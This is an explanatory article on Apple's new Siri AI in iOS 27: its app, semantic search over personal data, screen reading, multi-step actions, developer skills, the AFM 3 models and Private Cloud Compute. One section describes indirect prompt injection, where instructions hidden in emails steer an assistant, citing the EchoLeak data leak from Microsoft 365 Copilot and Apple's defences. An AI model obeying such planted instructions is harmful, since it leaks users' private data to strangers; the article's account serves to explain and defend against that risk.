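The session begins as a quick question and becomes a conversation when the user asks a second one, so the user never has to decide first whether to search, give a command or start a chat. With a separate chatbot, the user would have had to open its app and, unless it had access to their messages, type in what each guest was bringing.

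### Why did Apple make an app after all?

A year earlier, Apple's executives had spoken as if they would never release a Siri app of this kind. In Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview*, held after the WWDC keynote in June 2025, Federighi and Joswiak discussed the Siri delay with Mark Spoonauer of Tom's Guide and Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar. Federighi made the remark about "some chat experience" that Gurman later quoted, and also said, "We were very clear this wasn't about us building a chatbot." In another interview that week, he and Joswiak told the journalist Joanna Stern that Apple wanted AI in everything people did with their devices, "not a bolt-on chatbot on the side".

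When a journalist at Apple Park reminded him of this in June 2026, Federighi said that Apple's view had not changed. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi explains why Apple made a Siri chatbot app after all* printed his full answer. He said Apple still did not see Siri as a separate chatbot, which he described as "an unintegrated place you go and chit-chat". But people would want to return to a conversation, to continue it or to look something up, and Apple "did go back and forth" on how they should do so. It chose an app because iPhone users would most naturally look for one on the home screen. He said the app offered the same abilities as the Siri built into the rest of the system.

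Federighi made a similar distinction in an interview with the program Mostly Human, reported in MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2026). When asked whether people could use the new Siri to create an AI girlfriend or boyfriend, he said absolutely not. He thought many existing chatbots were built to keep people talking, and he wanted Siri to help people in the moment. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'* (2026) found some irony in his criticism of competitors, given Apple's own trouble with Siri.

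Others thought Apple was simply catching up. Engadget called iOS 27 an attempt to close the gap with assistants from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Popular Science wrote in *Every cool thing you can do with Apple’s new Siri AI app* (2026) that Apple had needed another two years to bring Siri up to the level of Gemini and ChatGPT. Readers were blunter in the comments on MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Explains Why Apple Pivoted to a Siri Chatbot App* (2026). In the most popular comment, a reader complained that Federighi could just have said Apple had changed its mind because of what customers expected. Another reader took his answer as corporate language for copying rivals, though a third thought returning to an old conversation was a perfect reason to have an app.

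The design partly supports Federighi. Apple's user guide lists seven ways to activate Siri, including the side button and the camera, but not opening the app. The app also leaves out timers and songs, which makes sense if its purpose is to keep conversations.

Still, he explained the app better than he explained why it was necessary. An archive is useful only once an assistant gives long answers and discusses people's documents, and ChatGPT had made that kind of assistant familiar. Besides serving as an archive, the app lets people start new conversations and upload files, much as ChatGPT does. Apple still believed Siri should be available everywhere on the device, but it no longer objected to offering a chatbot.

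Federighi's answer also bears on the dispute over Gurman's January report, which said Apple did not plan to release the app it was testing. If Apple went back and forth, Gurman's sources could have been right in both January and March. Federighi gave no dates, so his remark does not prove that the plan changed between those reports, but it makes the change more believable than it was on Gurman's word alone.

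## What can the new Siri learn from personal data, the screen and the web?

In Rockwell's potluck demonstration, Siri found the dishes in the user's text messages and used information from outside the phone for the drinks. It can also use whatever is on the screen. Gurman had reported all three sources in March, and Apple announced them on June 8 as personal context understanding, onscreen awareness and broad world knowledge.

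### Personal context and the Spotlight index

iOS 27 prepares an index, a searchable catalog of the messages, emails, files, photos, notes and other content on the device, because a phone can't read through years of email for every question. Spotlight already had an index, but Apple overhauled it for iOS 27 so that Siri could search by meaning as well as keyword.

A keyword search finds items that contain the words the user typed, so a search for "movies" would miss a message that reads "You have to see Casablanca". Semantic search looks for related meanings and can find that message because it treats a film title as related to films. An Apple engineer gave a similar example in *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a WWDC talk for developers. Semantic search usually relies on a model that turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar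 meanings. It does the same to the user's question and looks for the closest matches. The drawback is that it can also return items that are only loosely related to the question.

The Spotlight index stays on the device, and Apple does not receive it or copy it to the user's other devices, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why Spotlight Indexing Can Take Days After an Update* (2026). Each device therefore has to build its own. Apple says this can take "hours or even days", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple says these three things can speed up the new Spotlight indexing*. It goes faster when the device is idle, plugged in and online. Later updates to the index are much quicker.

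9to5Mac reported that indexing during the beta seemed fast for some people and took days for others. Individual users described waits of 12 hours to more than ten days. To shorten the wait in September, Apple used iOS 26.6, a summer update to the previous system, to start preparing the index in advance. Stuff noted that slow indexing had kept some personal context features from working as well as they should.

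### Finding a hotel confirmation number

One of Apple's examples in June was finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email. A layer of software called the system orchestrator coordinates the work, passing data between the index, the screen and the tools that act inside apps, as Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains. Apple's documents suggest roughly this sequence:

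1. Before anyone asks, Spotlight adds the hotel's email to the index. The phone may first have to download the message, which is why Apple recommends Wi-Fi during indexing.
2. The user asks, "What's the confirmation number for my hotel in Lisbon?" Software on the phone or on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers works out that the answer is probably in the user's own apps.
3. Siri searches the index on the phone. The email might be headed "Your stay with us" and call the number a "booking reference". A keyword search for "hotel confirmation number" could miss it, but a search by meaning can connect the two.
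4. The orchestrator passes the relevant text to a language model. Apple says that Apple Intelligence is designed to identify the data a model needs for a task, so the model should get this email and perhaps a few similar ones, but not the whole mailbox.
5. The model picks the number out from the dates, prices and phone numbers around it, and Siri shows it to the user.

The index stays on the phone, but the question and the email may leave it. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 26, 2026, says the company may send a request to Private Cloud Compute even to decide whether the phone could handle it.

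Testers had trouble with this kind of search in the summer betas. In MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, a reviewer who had used Siri AI for a month wrote that personal context had "literally never worked" for him. Siri could find recent texts but struggled with older ones. When he asked when his team had taken time off the previous summer, Siri failed to find the email newsletter that listed the dates. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work found them in a minute.

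Techlicious got similar results. Siri found a recent payment in Messages but needed a correction to find the latest one. It reported no record of calls from a contact who had phoned several times, and it found none of the tester's completed reminders about calling an accountant.

iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up*, written in the week of WWDC, reported better results. The writer asked Siri when he got his current car, and it found a calendar appointment from that day without being told where to look. It was off by several years on when his cat had died, but his devices were still indexing.

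An unfinished index is less likely to explain the MacStories failures, since a month is longer than most people seem to have waited for indexing to finish. All of these tests came before the September release, so they show only that searching older data was a weak point during the summer.

### Notes and other companies' apps

Gurman had listed notes, along with messages and emails, among the personal data Siri would use. In its June announcement, Apple mentioned messages, emails and photos "and more", without naming notes. However, Apple says on its product page that Siri AI can "pull up the details from a note you saved", and MacRumors includes notes in its list of what Siri can search. This feature was unreliable in the July beta. When the MacStories reviewer asked for the notes in a particular folder, Siri returned an empty list. It also wrongly told him that a note contained no links.

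Apps from other companies have to add their content to Spotlight themselves. A developer first describes each item as an "entity", stating what it is, how to identify it and which details matter. In a messaging app, each message would be an entity with an author and a text. The developer then matches the entity to one of Apple's standard definitions, so that Siri can recognize it as a message, and adds it to the index. The app must also update the index as people add, change and delete items.

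Some content doesn't suit an index because there is too much of it, it changes too often, or it is on a company's server. Siri can then pass the user's words to the app, which runs its own search and returns the matches. The developer keeps control of the search, but Siri can't match by meaning.

The quality of Siri's answers about an app therefore depends on how much work its developer has done. Lovejoy (2026) reports in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* that the first signs of third-party data appeared in the third developer beta. Siri could report the remaining battery charge from some electric-car apps, though a colleague of Lovejoy's got no result with his own car.

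Adding content to Spotlight was not always enough for Siri to use it, either. In *IndexedEntities and Siri AI*, a post on Apple's developer site, the developer of a campus app complained that the app's buildings and assignments appeared in an ordinary Spotlight search, but Siri searched the web instead of using them.

### What can Siri read on the screen?

Apple (2026) told developers that Siri can read the text on the screen when a user starts a request, which suggests that it doesn't watch the screen continuously. Siri can also analyze pictures. For example, MacRumors says it can tell a user where a photo was taken if the photo shows something recognizable.

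Without help from the app, Siri can access only what is visible on the screen. If a music app is showing an album, for example, Siri can read the song titles but can't play one of the songs, and it may not be able to name the artist if the name isn't shown.

Developers can fix this by linking what is on the screen to the entities they have already described. A request like "Play the third one" then works because Siri can identify the third song and refer to it. The links can also cover items the user has selected and then scrolled out of view.

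Testers had more success with questions about what was on the screen than with questions about old emails. The MacStories reviewer was looking at a route from Gaeta to Rome in Apple Maps and told Siri, in a mixture of English and Italian, that he wanted fewer mountains and more motorway. Siri suggested joining the motorway at Cassino, which turned out to be good advice. Techlicious asked for a translation of a LinkedIn profile that was mostly in Mandarin. Siri offered a button that opened the Translate app with the translation already there, rather than translating the profile on the spot. Questions about the screen are easier in one respect, since Siri doesn't have to find the right item among thousands.

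### Answers from the web

A language model learns from text collected before its release, which can't include last night's score. For current information, Siri sends all or part of the question to Apple's search service, and the model writes an answer from the results. Bloomberg described a similar system, World Knowledge Answers, as early as September 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence & Siri Revamp In 2026* (2025).

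Techlicious asked Siri about World Cup results and got an answer instead of the old list of links. Siri also understood a follow-up question about the number of red cards in the game. Web questions were slightly slower than the other kinds in that test.

Siri shows its sources, and iDrop News found links to them under each paragraph. When the site's writer asked about the Toronto Public Library's rules on food and drink, Siri's answer happened to be right, but the links led to the rules of nearby university libraries. Without the links, he might not have noticed that Siri was describing the wrong institution. The feature was unfinished in July, when the MacStories reviewer found some source panels empty, including one that should have linked to his emails.

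Web questions have weaker privacy protection than personal ones. Apple's promise not to keep data applies to Private Cloud Compute, but the company stores searches by default, including those made through Siri, and uses them to improve its products. Apple's *Search & Privacy* says the searches are attached to a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's Apple Account. This makes it hard to connect a stored question to a person, unless the question itself contains a name or an address. Apple may also collect the user's location and topics of interest, but not search results that show files on the device.

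### Instructions hidden in other people's text

An assistant that reads a user's email also reads what strangers have sent. A language model receives the user's request and the text of the email together and cannot reliably distinguish commands from other text, so it may follow an instruction contained in the email. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker hides the instruction in material the assistant will read instead of entering it directly.

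Apple postponed the new Siri in March 2025. In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, Willison said he had a hunch that security might be part of the reason. Siri would combine private data, text from strangers and the ability to act, which he considered the worst possible combination. Apple never confirmed his hunch, and the reliability problems were enough to explain a delay.

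But Apple's engineers share his view of the danger. *Secure your app*, their talk at WWDC in June 2026, cited Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. They extended the last item to any action with side effects, such as deleting photos or spending money, and said solving the problem was still "an active research area".

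Such attacks have worked on comparable products. Scientific American describes EchoLeak, a flaw Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. A single email could make the assistant leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. Private Cloud Compute would not prevent this kind of attack, because it protects data from people who might look at the servers, while the attacker here tricks the assistant into misusing data it already has permission to read.

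Apple says it limits what the model can do and treats outside content as data, not instructions, according to the summary of Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026). The second measure is hard to guarantee because, although developers can label text as untrusted before a model reads it, a well-written attack might overcome the label, as *Secure your app* acknowledges. *Secure your app* recommends starting with fixed checks that work whatever the model decides, and describes two that apply when Siri acts in apps.

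Siri asks for confirmation before risky actions. Whether it asks depends on the type of action and the circumstances, and it is more likely to ask before deleting something, sending data out or changing shared content. Siri might move a private appointment without asking but check with the user before changing a lunch that other people are attending. Because Siri works from the lock screen, Apple also requires people to unlock the phone before certain sensitive actions. Developers can make that rule stricter for their own apps, but not looser.

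Confirmations have limits. Siri treats an item as private unless the app has marked it as shared, so a careless developer can weaken the check by failing to mark shared items. Users may also approve a request without reading it. A confirmation protects only against unwanted actions, so a deceptive email could still distort a summary Siri gives the user.

No one appears to have published a successful prompt injection against Siri AI. That is weak evidence of safety, since Scientific American reported in June that no independent researchers had yet tested it in real use. In April, researchers reported an attack on the older on-device Apple Intelligence model, and AppleInsider wrote that Apple had strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4.

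### What can users turn off?

Siri Classic, the older assistant, does not send requests to Private Cloud Compute. People who use Siri AI have several ways to limit or check what it does with their data:

| Setting | What it does |
|---|---|
| Excluded Apps | Stops Siri from acting in an app, using information from it to personalize Siri, or using its data for suggestions in other apps |
| Help Apple Improve Search | On by default; turning it off stops Apple from storing searches to improve Search |
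| Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence | Off unless the user agrees; lets Apple store and review what people say to Siri, including conversations in the Siri app |
| Apple Intelligence & PCC Report | Records which requests went to Private Cloud Compute or to an outside assistant, in a file the user can export |

The two "improve" settings overlap. If someone has agreed to help improve Siri, Apple keeps storing the searches they make through Siri even after they turn off the "improve" setting for search. Employers and schools can also restrict Siri's features on the devices they manage.

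## Can Siri carry out several commands from one request?

The older Siri matched each request to one known task, so a sentence with two tasks tended to confuse it. After Gurman's March 31 report, a MacRumors reader joked about asking for a 30-minute timer and a reminder when five minutes remained, and getting a 35-minute timer. Users could give a second command after the first, but Siri could "only barely" handle follow-ups that referred to an earlier question, according to heise online's *Siri*.

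Gurman's example of the new ability is a single prompt that would have Siri check the forecast, create a calendar entry and send a text. Thurrott's *Apple Wants Siri to Act on Multiple Requests at Once* quoted the passage, in which Gurman also called Siri a "laggard" for requiring a separate request for each task.

### What a combined request involves

If a user says, "What's the weather tomorrow, add the dentist on Friday at ten, and tell Sam I'm running late," Siri first has to split the request into three tasks. It can't rely on the word "and" to separate them, because "Tell Sam I'll bring bread and wine" is a single task. It then has to choose an action for each task: a forecast from Weather, a new event in Calendar and a text in Messages. It also has to work out details such as which Friday and which Sam, and ask the user if they're unclear. It may need the user's confirmation before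 sending the message.

These three tasks are independent, so Siri can do them in any order. If Calendar fails, the forecast and the message are still useful, and Siri only has to tell the user what is missing.

"Get directions to the restaurant and send them to Sam" is shorter but harder, because the second task needs the result of the first:

1. Siri splits the request into finding a route and sending a message. It has to work out that "them" means the directions, which don't exist yet.
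2. It chooses an action in Maps and another in Messages.
3. It fills in the restaurant, the right Sam and a starting point. The user's own location is the obvious choice, but if Sam is coming from somewhere else, perfectly correct directions will be useless to him.
4. It runs the Maps action first and keeps the result in a form that Messages can accept, such as a link.
5. It puts the link in a message and, if confirmation is needed, shows the user the draft before sending it.
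6. If Maps finds no route, Siri should stop and explain, not send Sam an empty message. If only the message fails, the user still has the directions.

A small change in wording can make one task depend on the result of another. The request "If it's going to rain tomorrow, move lunch to Friday and let Sam know" uses the same three apps as the dentist request, but a wrong forecast would lead to a wrong appointment and a wrong message.

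### How errors add up

If each step succeeds 95% of the time and steps fail independently, all three steps succeed about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). All five steps of a longer request succeed about 77% of the time, and all ten steps about 60%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time. These figures are calculated from assumed success rates, not measured from Siri.

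In practice, errors are not always independent. If Siri mishears a name, every step that uses the name will go wrong. An assistant that notices a failed step can also try again or ask the user, and so do better than the multiplication suggests. But the multiplication explains why an assistant can seem dependable with single commands and still fail often at longer requests.

When Apple was still aiming to release the new Siri with iOS 26.4, Gurman reported concerns that it might fail where "precision is nonnegotiable, like in health or banking apps", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Apple's big Siri 'overhaul' looks set for spring 2026*. Engineers were also struggling to make it work with enough apps.

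### App Intents, the App Toolbox and the system orchestrator

Language models usually connect to other software through tool calling. The model receives a list of available actions, including what each one does and what information it needs. It replies with the name of an action and the required information, and ordinary software carries out the action. The model then receives the result and can use it in the next step.

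On Apple's devices, developers describe those actions through App Intents, a set of programming tools. Apple engineer Michael Gorbach called it "the foundation for integrating your app with Siri and Apple Intelligence" in a WWDC talk quoted in Cassinelli's *App Intents Is The Foundation For Integrating Apps With Siri*. It was first used more narrowly, to supply actions for widgets, the iPhone's Action button and Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations.

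With App Intents, as with the older Siri, a developer writes the code for a particular task and specifies what information it needs, such as a destination for a route. The difference is that a language model can interpret a loosely worded request and choose a suitable action before that code runs.

Apple's June announcement named two other parts of the system, the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox. The system orchestrator, the coordinating software that also handles searches of personal data, can use both. Apple said that both work entirely on the device but did not explain the App Toolbox further. Its name and place in the design suggest that it holds the actions apps have offered to Siri. In the directions example, the index could help identify the restaurant if a friend had recommended it in a message, and the toolbox would supply the Maps and Messages actions.

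In a question titled *App Intents* on Apple's developer site, a developer asked how Siri chains several intents "to fulfill a compound natural-language request", and also asked about actions that take seconds or minutes to finish. Such delays matter when one task depends on another. For example, Siri can't send someone a booking reference until the booking has gone through.

In the September release, Siri AI also supported only some categories of app, each with standard definitions that Apple had prepared, according to Viticci (2026) in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*. An app could offer Siri an action if it resembled one Apple had already defined. The developer Jordan Morgan complained that "we still had to squeeze our apps into boxes Apple picked", in a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*.

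### What did Siri manage in tests?

In its June announcement, Apple says that Siri AI can act across apps and gives "editing and sharing a set of photos" as an example. Apple does not explicitly say that a user can ask for both actions at once. In another example, someone discusses with Siri what to bring to a potluck and then adds a recipe to Notes, which sounds like several requests in one conversation.

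Apple came closer to promising this in its keynote. Apple's Justin Titi asked Siri about World Cup matches, about dishes inspired by the two countries in one of them, and about a recipe his daughter had sent him. He then asked it to make a menu from these and text it to a group chat, according to Cult of Mac. Siri had to write the menu before sending it, and the menu also relied on the earlier answers. Because this was Apple's own demonstration, it is better evidence of what Apple wanted Siri to do than of how often Siri could do it.

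Two days later, MacRumors reported from its own hands-on test that Siri AI could do several tasks from one request. In July, MacStories reviewer Federico Viticci agreed that it could "often" do so, giving the example of setting several timers with one command. This is about the easiest case, since the timers are independent and all use the same action.

Siri did worse when he asked it to fetch his latest screenshot and use his existing shortcut to put it in a picture of a device frame. It found the wrong screenshot and could not carry out the two actions in sequence, though it told him so. When he asked it to copy the screenshot to the clipboard instead, it asked him to confirm and then said it couldn't do the task. An assistant should check that an action is possible before asking someone to approve it.

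Viticci often got a message saying only that something had gone wrong. It seemed to him that this happened more when Siri took longer over a request, which would be a particular problem for combined commands. A vague error message is also less helpful for combined commands, because the user needs to know which tasks Siri completed. Someone who repeats the dentist request could end up with two appointments and send Sam the same message twice.

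Gurman had better results when he tried the first developer beta. RedShark News' *Siri AI reaction* reports that he got Siri to read an email open in another company's app and create a calendar event from it. That takes two dependent steps, although the first is only reading. He also used Siri to move an appointment by naming the person he was meeting, rename it, and replace its dial-in number with a street address. RedShark News does not say whether he asked for those three changes in one request.

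Siri AI can carry out several commands from one request, a feature Gurman reported in March that Apple was testing. But these tests, which all used beta versions from June and July, give little reason to rely on it when one action needs the result of another. In advice to developers in November, Apple wrote that Siri knows about an app's actions "but may need additional guidance on which intent to use for a complex request", as quoted by Viticci. This suggests that the weakness remained after the September release.

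### Is Siri an agent?

In March, Gurman described Apple's goal as a systemwide AI agent. Siri AI is an agent in the broad sense of the word, because it can edit a calendar or send a text.

Viticci held Siri to a higher standard, comparing it with products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which can work on a task for a long time and perform many actions in a row. In July he wrote that the first version of Siri AI "can't be considered an 'agent'". In September, Viticci (2026) wrote in *iOS and iPadOS 27* that the finished version had very little in common with those products.

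He still thought Siri had an advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic could not match, because Apple controls the operating system. For example, in his July test of Reminders, Apple's to-do list app, Siri could fetch the tasks in two sections of a list, though it wrongly included one from another section. Claude can also connect to Reminders on the iPhone, but through an older and more limited set of tools. A weaker model with better access can therefore be more useful for everyday jobs if they are short.

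Apple's executives were cautious about the subject in June. According to RedShark News, Federighi called agentic functionality "experimental" but did not rule it out. The article quotes only that one word from him, so it is unclear whether he meant Apple's own work or agents in general. Rockwell described the new Siri's design as "a completely modern architecture" that Apple could extend. Neither man gave a date in those remarks.

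### What changed in the iOS 27.3 beta?

On November 3, 2026, Apple released the first beta of iOS 27.3 with what it called a Developer Preview of new Siri abilities. Greg Pierce, who makes the writing app Drafts, had not expected anything like it until the next WWDC, according to a post Tsai quoted.

The preview no longer limits developers to Apple's chosen categories. They can describe any action through App Intents and offer it to Siri. Apple's examples include checking a delivery, booking a table and placing an order. Siri can also find any type of content that an app adds to the Spotlight index, even if it doesn't fit one of Apple's standard definitions.

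Users won't always have to name the app. Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac, also quoted by Tsai, gave the example of someone waiting for a ride while a ride-sharing app shows the car's progress on screen. If the person says "change the ride address", Siri can work out which app to use.

For requests that need several actions, Apple added skills. A skill is a text file inside an app that tells Siri how to handle a certain kind of task: which actions to use, in what order, how to choose between similar items, and what to avoid. In one of Apple's examples, someone asks Siri to send their favorite sneakers to their partner in a particular messaging app. Apple's account of the request, combined with the components that Viticci found in the beta's code, suggests this sequence:

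1. The part of Siri that plans the work, called the "agentic planner" in the code, sees a list of available skills. The list has only their names and short descriptions, which saves the model from reading every app's instructions for every request.
2. If the shopping app has a suitable skill, the planner loads its full instructions.
3. Siri looks up the sneakers that the user has marked as a favorite in the shopping app. If there are two pairs, the skill can explain how to choose or tell Siri to ask.
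4. Siri works out who the user's partner is and finds that person in Contacts.
5. It passes the details of the sneakers to the messaging app, which sends them.

This request poses the same problem as the directions example, but it also requires a search for the right person. The skill gives the model information it might otherwise have to guess, such as the order of the steps. That can make planning mistakes less likely, but it can't help if the messaging app fails or the user has two contacts with the same name.

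The first beta included three of Apple's own skills, one of which gives Siri instructions for selecting and editing text in Notes. Viticci noticed that the instructions for managing files explained Apple's actions by comparing them to Bash commands, which programmers type to move, copy and delete files. A language model's training text probably includes many Bash commands, so the comparison explains the actions in familiar terms.

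Skills follow an existing format that other companies' agents can read. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith, whose post Tsai also reproduces, said Apple had "basically just implemented exactly what I was looking for". Anders Borum was also pleased but wanted a way to offer an action to Siri without also showing it in Shortcuts. A language model and a person building an automation may need the same function presented differently.

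These benefits come with a security risk. Apple's engineers try to stop Siri from following instructions hidden in emails and other outside text, but a skill is outside text that Siri is supposed to follow. A badly written skill could make Siri mishandle a request in every copy of an app, and Apple will need some way to catch malicious skills.

### When will Siri get wider control of apps?

The new abilities were not ready for ordinary users in early November. EconoTimes' *Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems* (2026) said customers could expect the first integrations within a few months. Levytam's *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (2026) said developers could start testing among themselves immediately but would have to wait until spring to submit their updated apps to the App Store.

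Apple's own apps were further along. The company said in November that it had started adding the abilities to fifteen of them, including Calendar, Mail, Maps, Messages, Photos and Safari. For instance, Siri would be able to find a coffee shop the user visited last week, or archive files that nobody had opened in over a year. Archiving suits an agent well because it is tedious for a person and may involve hundreds of files. It would make sense for Siri to ask first, though, since an old file can still be important.

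On November 8, AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reported that people with the iOS 27.3 developer beta could already have Siri handle some tasks, and that Apple was looking at ways to make Siri more useful as rival AI apps improved. The beta is compatible with a spring release, since features often spend months in testing. Apple first previewed control within apps in June 2024, so a spring 2027 release would come almost three years later.

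Gurman reported in early December that Apple had discussed a more distant possibility, an App Store for AI agents (Levytam, *Apple Considers an App Store for AI Agents*, December 6, 2026). Under one proposal, downloading an iPhone app would automatically install an accompanying agent. *Apple weighs App Store for AI agents to protect core business* (MacDailyNews, 2026) compared this to iMessage extensions, add-ons for Apple's Messages app that come bundled with some iPhone apps.

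If people ask an agent to order dinner, they have less reason to browse for a restaurant app or open one they already have. MacDailyNews pointed out that tying each agent to an app would let Apple keep its existing store and the familiar grid of icons.

The December report is weaker evidence of a future product than Gurman had for most of his March claims. It describes internal discussions and a concept under consideration, while those claims concerned features that Apple was planning, building or testing. The proposal also differs from the App Store section for Extensions that he described in March, a place to find outside assistants that work with Siri.

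Companion agents could take over some of Siri's planning. With skills, an app supplies instructions and Siri plans how to use them. An airline's agent could instead handle a whole task, such as rebooking a cancelled flight, and return only the result. But a request to rebook the flight and text the new arrival time to Sam would still involve two apps, so Siri or another coordinator would have to wait for the airline's result and pass the new time to Messages.

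## Which AI models run the new Siri, and what does Google supply?

On January 12, 2026, ten weeks before Gurman described the Siri app, Apple and Google announced that the next Apple Foundation Models (AFM) would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". AFM are the AI models behind Apple Intelligence, and Gemini is Google's family of large language models as well as its chatbot. In a joint statement on Google's blog (Google, 2026), the companies described a "multi-year collaboration" that would help power a more personal Siri that year. They said Apple had concluded that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" for Apple's models.

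The statement was two paragraphs long and gave no price or technical details. Daring Fireball (2026) quotes a passage reporting that Apple declined to discuss the terms with CNBC. Google referred CNBC back to the statement.

The best-known details of the deal therefore come from the press. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a January article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected them. Bloomberg reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year, and the Financial Times reported that the deal was a cloud-computing contract, not a license. Bloomberg also reported that Google had modified a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to run on Apple's servers. A more capable model would follow for iOS 27 and might run on Google's servers.

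In June, Apple confirmed the reported use of Google's servers for its most capable model. Neither company appears to have confirmed the price or the parameter count. The reported price is small compared with the roughly $20 billion a year that, according to the same article, Google pays Apple to be the default search engine on iPhones.

### The five AFM 3 models

The third generation, AFM 3, appeared on June 8. Apple describes five models:

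| Model | What Apple uses it for | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | General work with text and images; 3 billion parameters | On the device |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Siri's expressive voices, dictation and other features; 20 billion parameters | On Apple's more powerful devices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Most requests that need a server | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Creating and editing images | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips |
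| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning and tasks that require the use of tools | Private Cloud Compute, on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers |

The system orchestrator coordinates Siri's searches and actions and also selects the model for each request. The choice depends on how complex the request is and how much personal context it needs, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, which covers a talk Apple executives gave journalists after the WWDC keynote.

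Apple did not say which model handles which kind of Siri request. Its descriptions suggest that Core Advanced reads answers aloud on devices that can run it, and that Cloud Pro may handle requests such as finding a route and sending it to a friend. Some features that depend on the server models have daily limits, which are higher for most subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service (Apple, 2026).

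### How does a 20-billion-parameter model fit on a phone?

A phone keeps apps and photos in flash storage, which is large but slow. To run a program, it copies what it needs into DRAM, a much faster and smaller working memory. A language model normally has to fit entirely in DRAM because it reuses its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces.

If each parameter takes up 4 bits, Core Advanced's 20 billion parameters need 10 GB. An iPhone 16 has 8 GB of DRAM, so the full model would not fit even with every other app closed. But Core Advanced uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, which take up 0.5 to 2 GB.

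Many large models already use only some of their parameters at a time. In a "mixture of experts", developers divide much of the model into groups of parameters called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

Apple's solution is to change experts less often. It comes from a technique that Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, developed mostly at Apple. "Pruning" usually means cutting parameters out of a model for good. Hou and colleagues instead trained a small predictor together with the language model. The predictor reads the user's instruction and selects the parameters that suit it, so each instruction gets its own pruned model. In Core Advanced, the process works like this:

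1. The full model sits in flash storage. A small part of it stays in DRAM, including "shared experts" that every request uses.
2. The user makes a request. A small block of the model processes the whole prompt and selects a set of additional experts.
3. The device copies those experts into DRAM and combines them with the shared ones. Together they work like an ordinary small model.
4. The model writes its answer with that set and periodically selects a new one.

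How often the model changes experts affects its speed. In an invented but plausible example, flash storage delivers 3 GB a second and a new set of experts takes up 1 GB, so each change takes a third of a second. A model that changed experts for every token would take more than half a minute to write a hundred tokens. If it changed them every 32 tokens, the copying would add only about a hundredth of a second per token.

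Apple also sets the number of active parameters in advance for each feature. The new voices and dictation use 1 billion, the minimum.

In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Julien Simon (2026) measured Core Advanced on a MacBook Pro without opening Apple's files. The model's file is 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits per parameter. That is half the 4 bits assumed above and would reduce the active part to between 0.25 and 1 GB. Simon also found that the model selects experts about every 32 tokens, so Apple's statement that it chooses them "per prompt" holds only for short answers.

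Just after a long request, the model and its separate safety models were using 2.0 GiB of memory (a GiB is slightly more than a GB), while a comparable open model was using about 15 GiB. On 20 math problems, Core Advanced used about a third of the energy of the best open model in the test, but it ranked last of the four models in math. Apple's guide advises developers not to use the on-device model for basic math, code or logical reasoning.

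### How does Private Cloud Compute handle a request?

A server has to read a question to answer it, so Apple can't keep its privacy promise for Private Cloud Compute by encryption alone.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, examined the software on Apple's devices to see whether it followed the published design. They describe two kinds of digital token, which work like a membership card and a strip of tickets. (These have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model writes.)

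1. The device proves to an Apple identity service that it may use the system and receives a long-lived token, the membership card. Apple signs the card without seeing its final contents, a method known as a blind signature, so it cannot later connect the card to the person who received it.
2. The device shows the card to another Apple service and gets a batch of one-time tokens, the tickets. It does this through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's internet address from Apple.
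3. When the user asks something that needs a server, the device checks cryptographic evidence of what software the server is running. It then encrypts the question and the card so that only the server can read them.
4. The device sends the encrypted package and one ticket through the relay. The relay knows the internet address but can't read the question.
5. A gateway checks the ticket and passes the package to the server. The server decrypts the question, checks the card, runs the model and returns the answer. Its software is then supposed to delete the question.

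Most of these steps hide the user's identity, but they don't help if the request itself contains a name. Cryptography also can't force a server to delete the data it has processed. Deletion depends on the server's software, so Apple lets outsiders inspect that software.

The researchers confirmed that Apple's devices follow this design, but the token checks were looser than Apple's documents described. They could use a "one-time" token between two and five times. The servers accepted a ticket from one device with a card from another, and did not check the card's signature. A ticket could also be linked to its card, which would show that several requests came from the same device, but only the server that answers the request receives all the information needed to do that.

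None of these flaws let the researchers read another person's questions. They mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service and how much they use it. The tests also showed that replies did not depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with a system that stores nothing but does not prove it, since a server could store questions without using them.

Dittmar and colleagues found no setting to keep Apple Intelligence entirely local and no notice when a request went to a server. In the older version of macOS they studied, proofreading ran on the Mac, but summarizing an email used a server. The exportable report lists server requests only after they are sent.

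### What changed when Google became a host?

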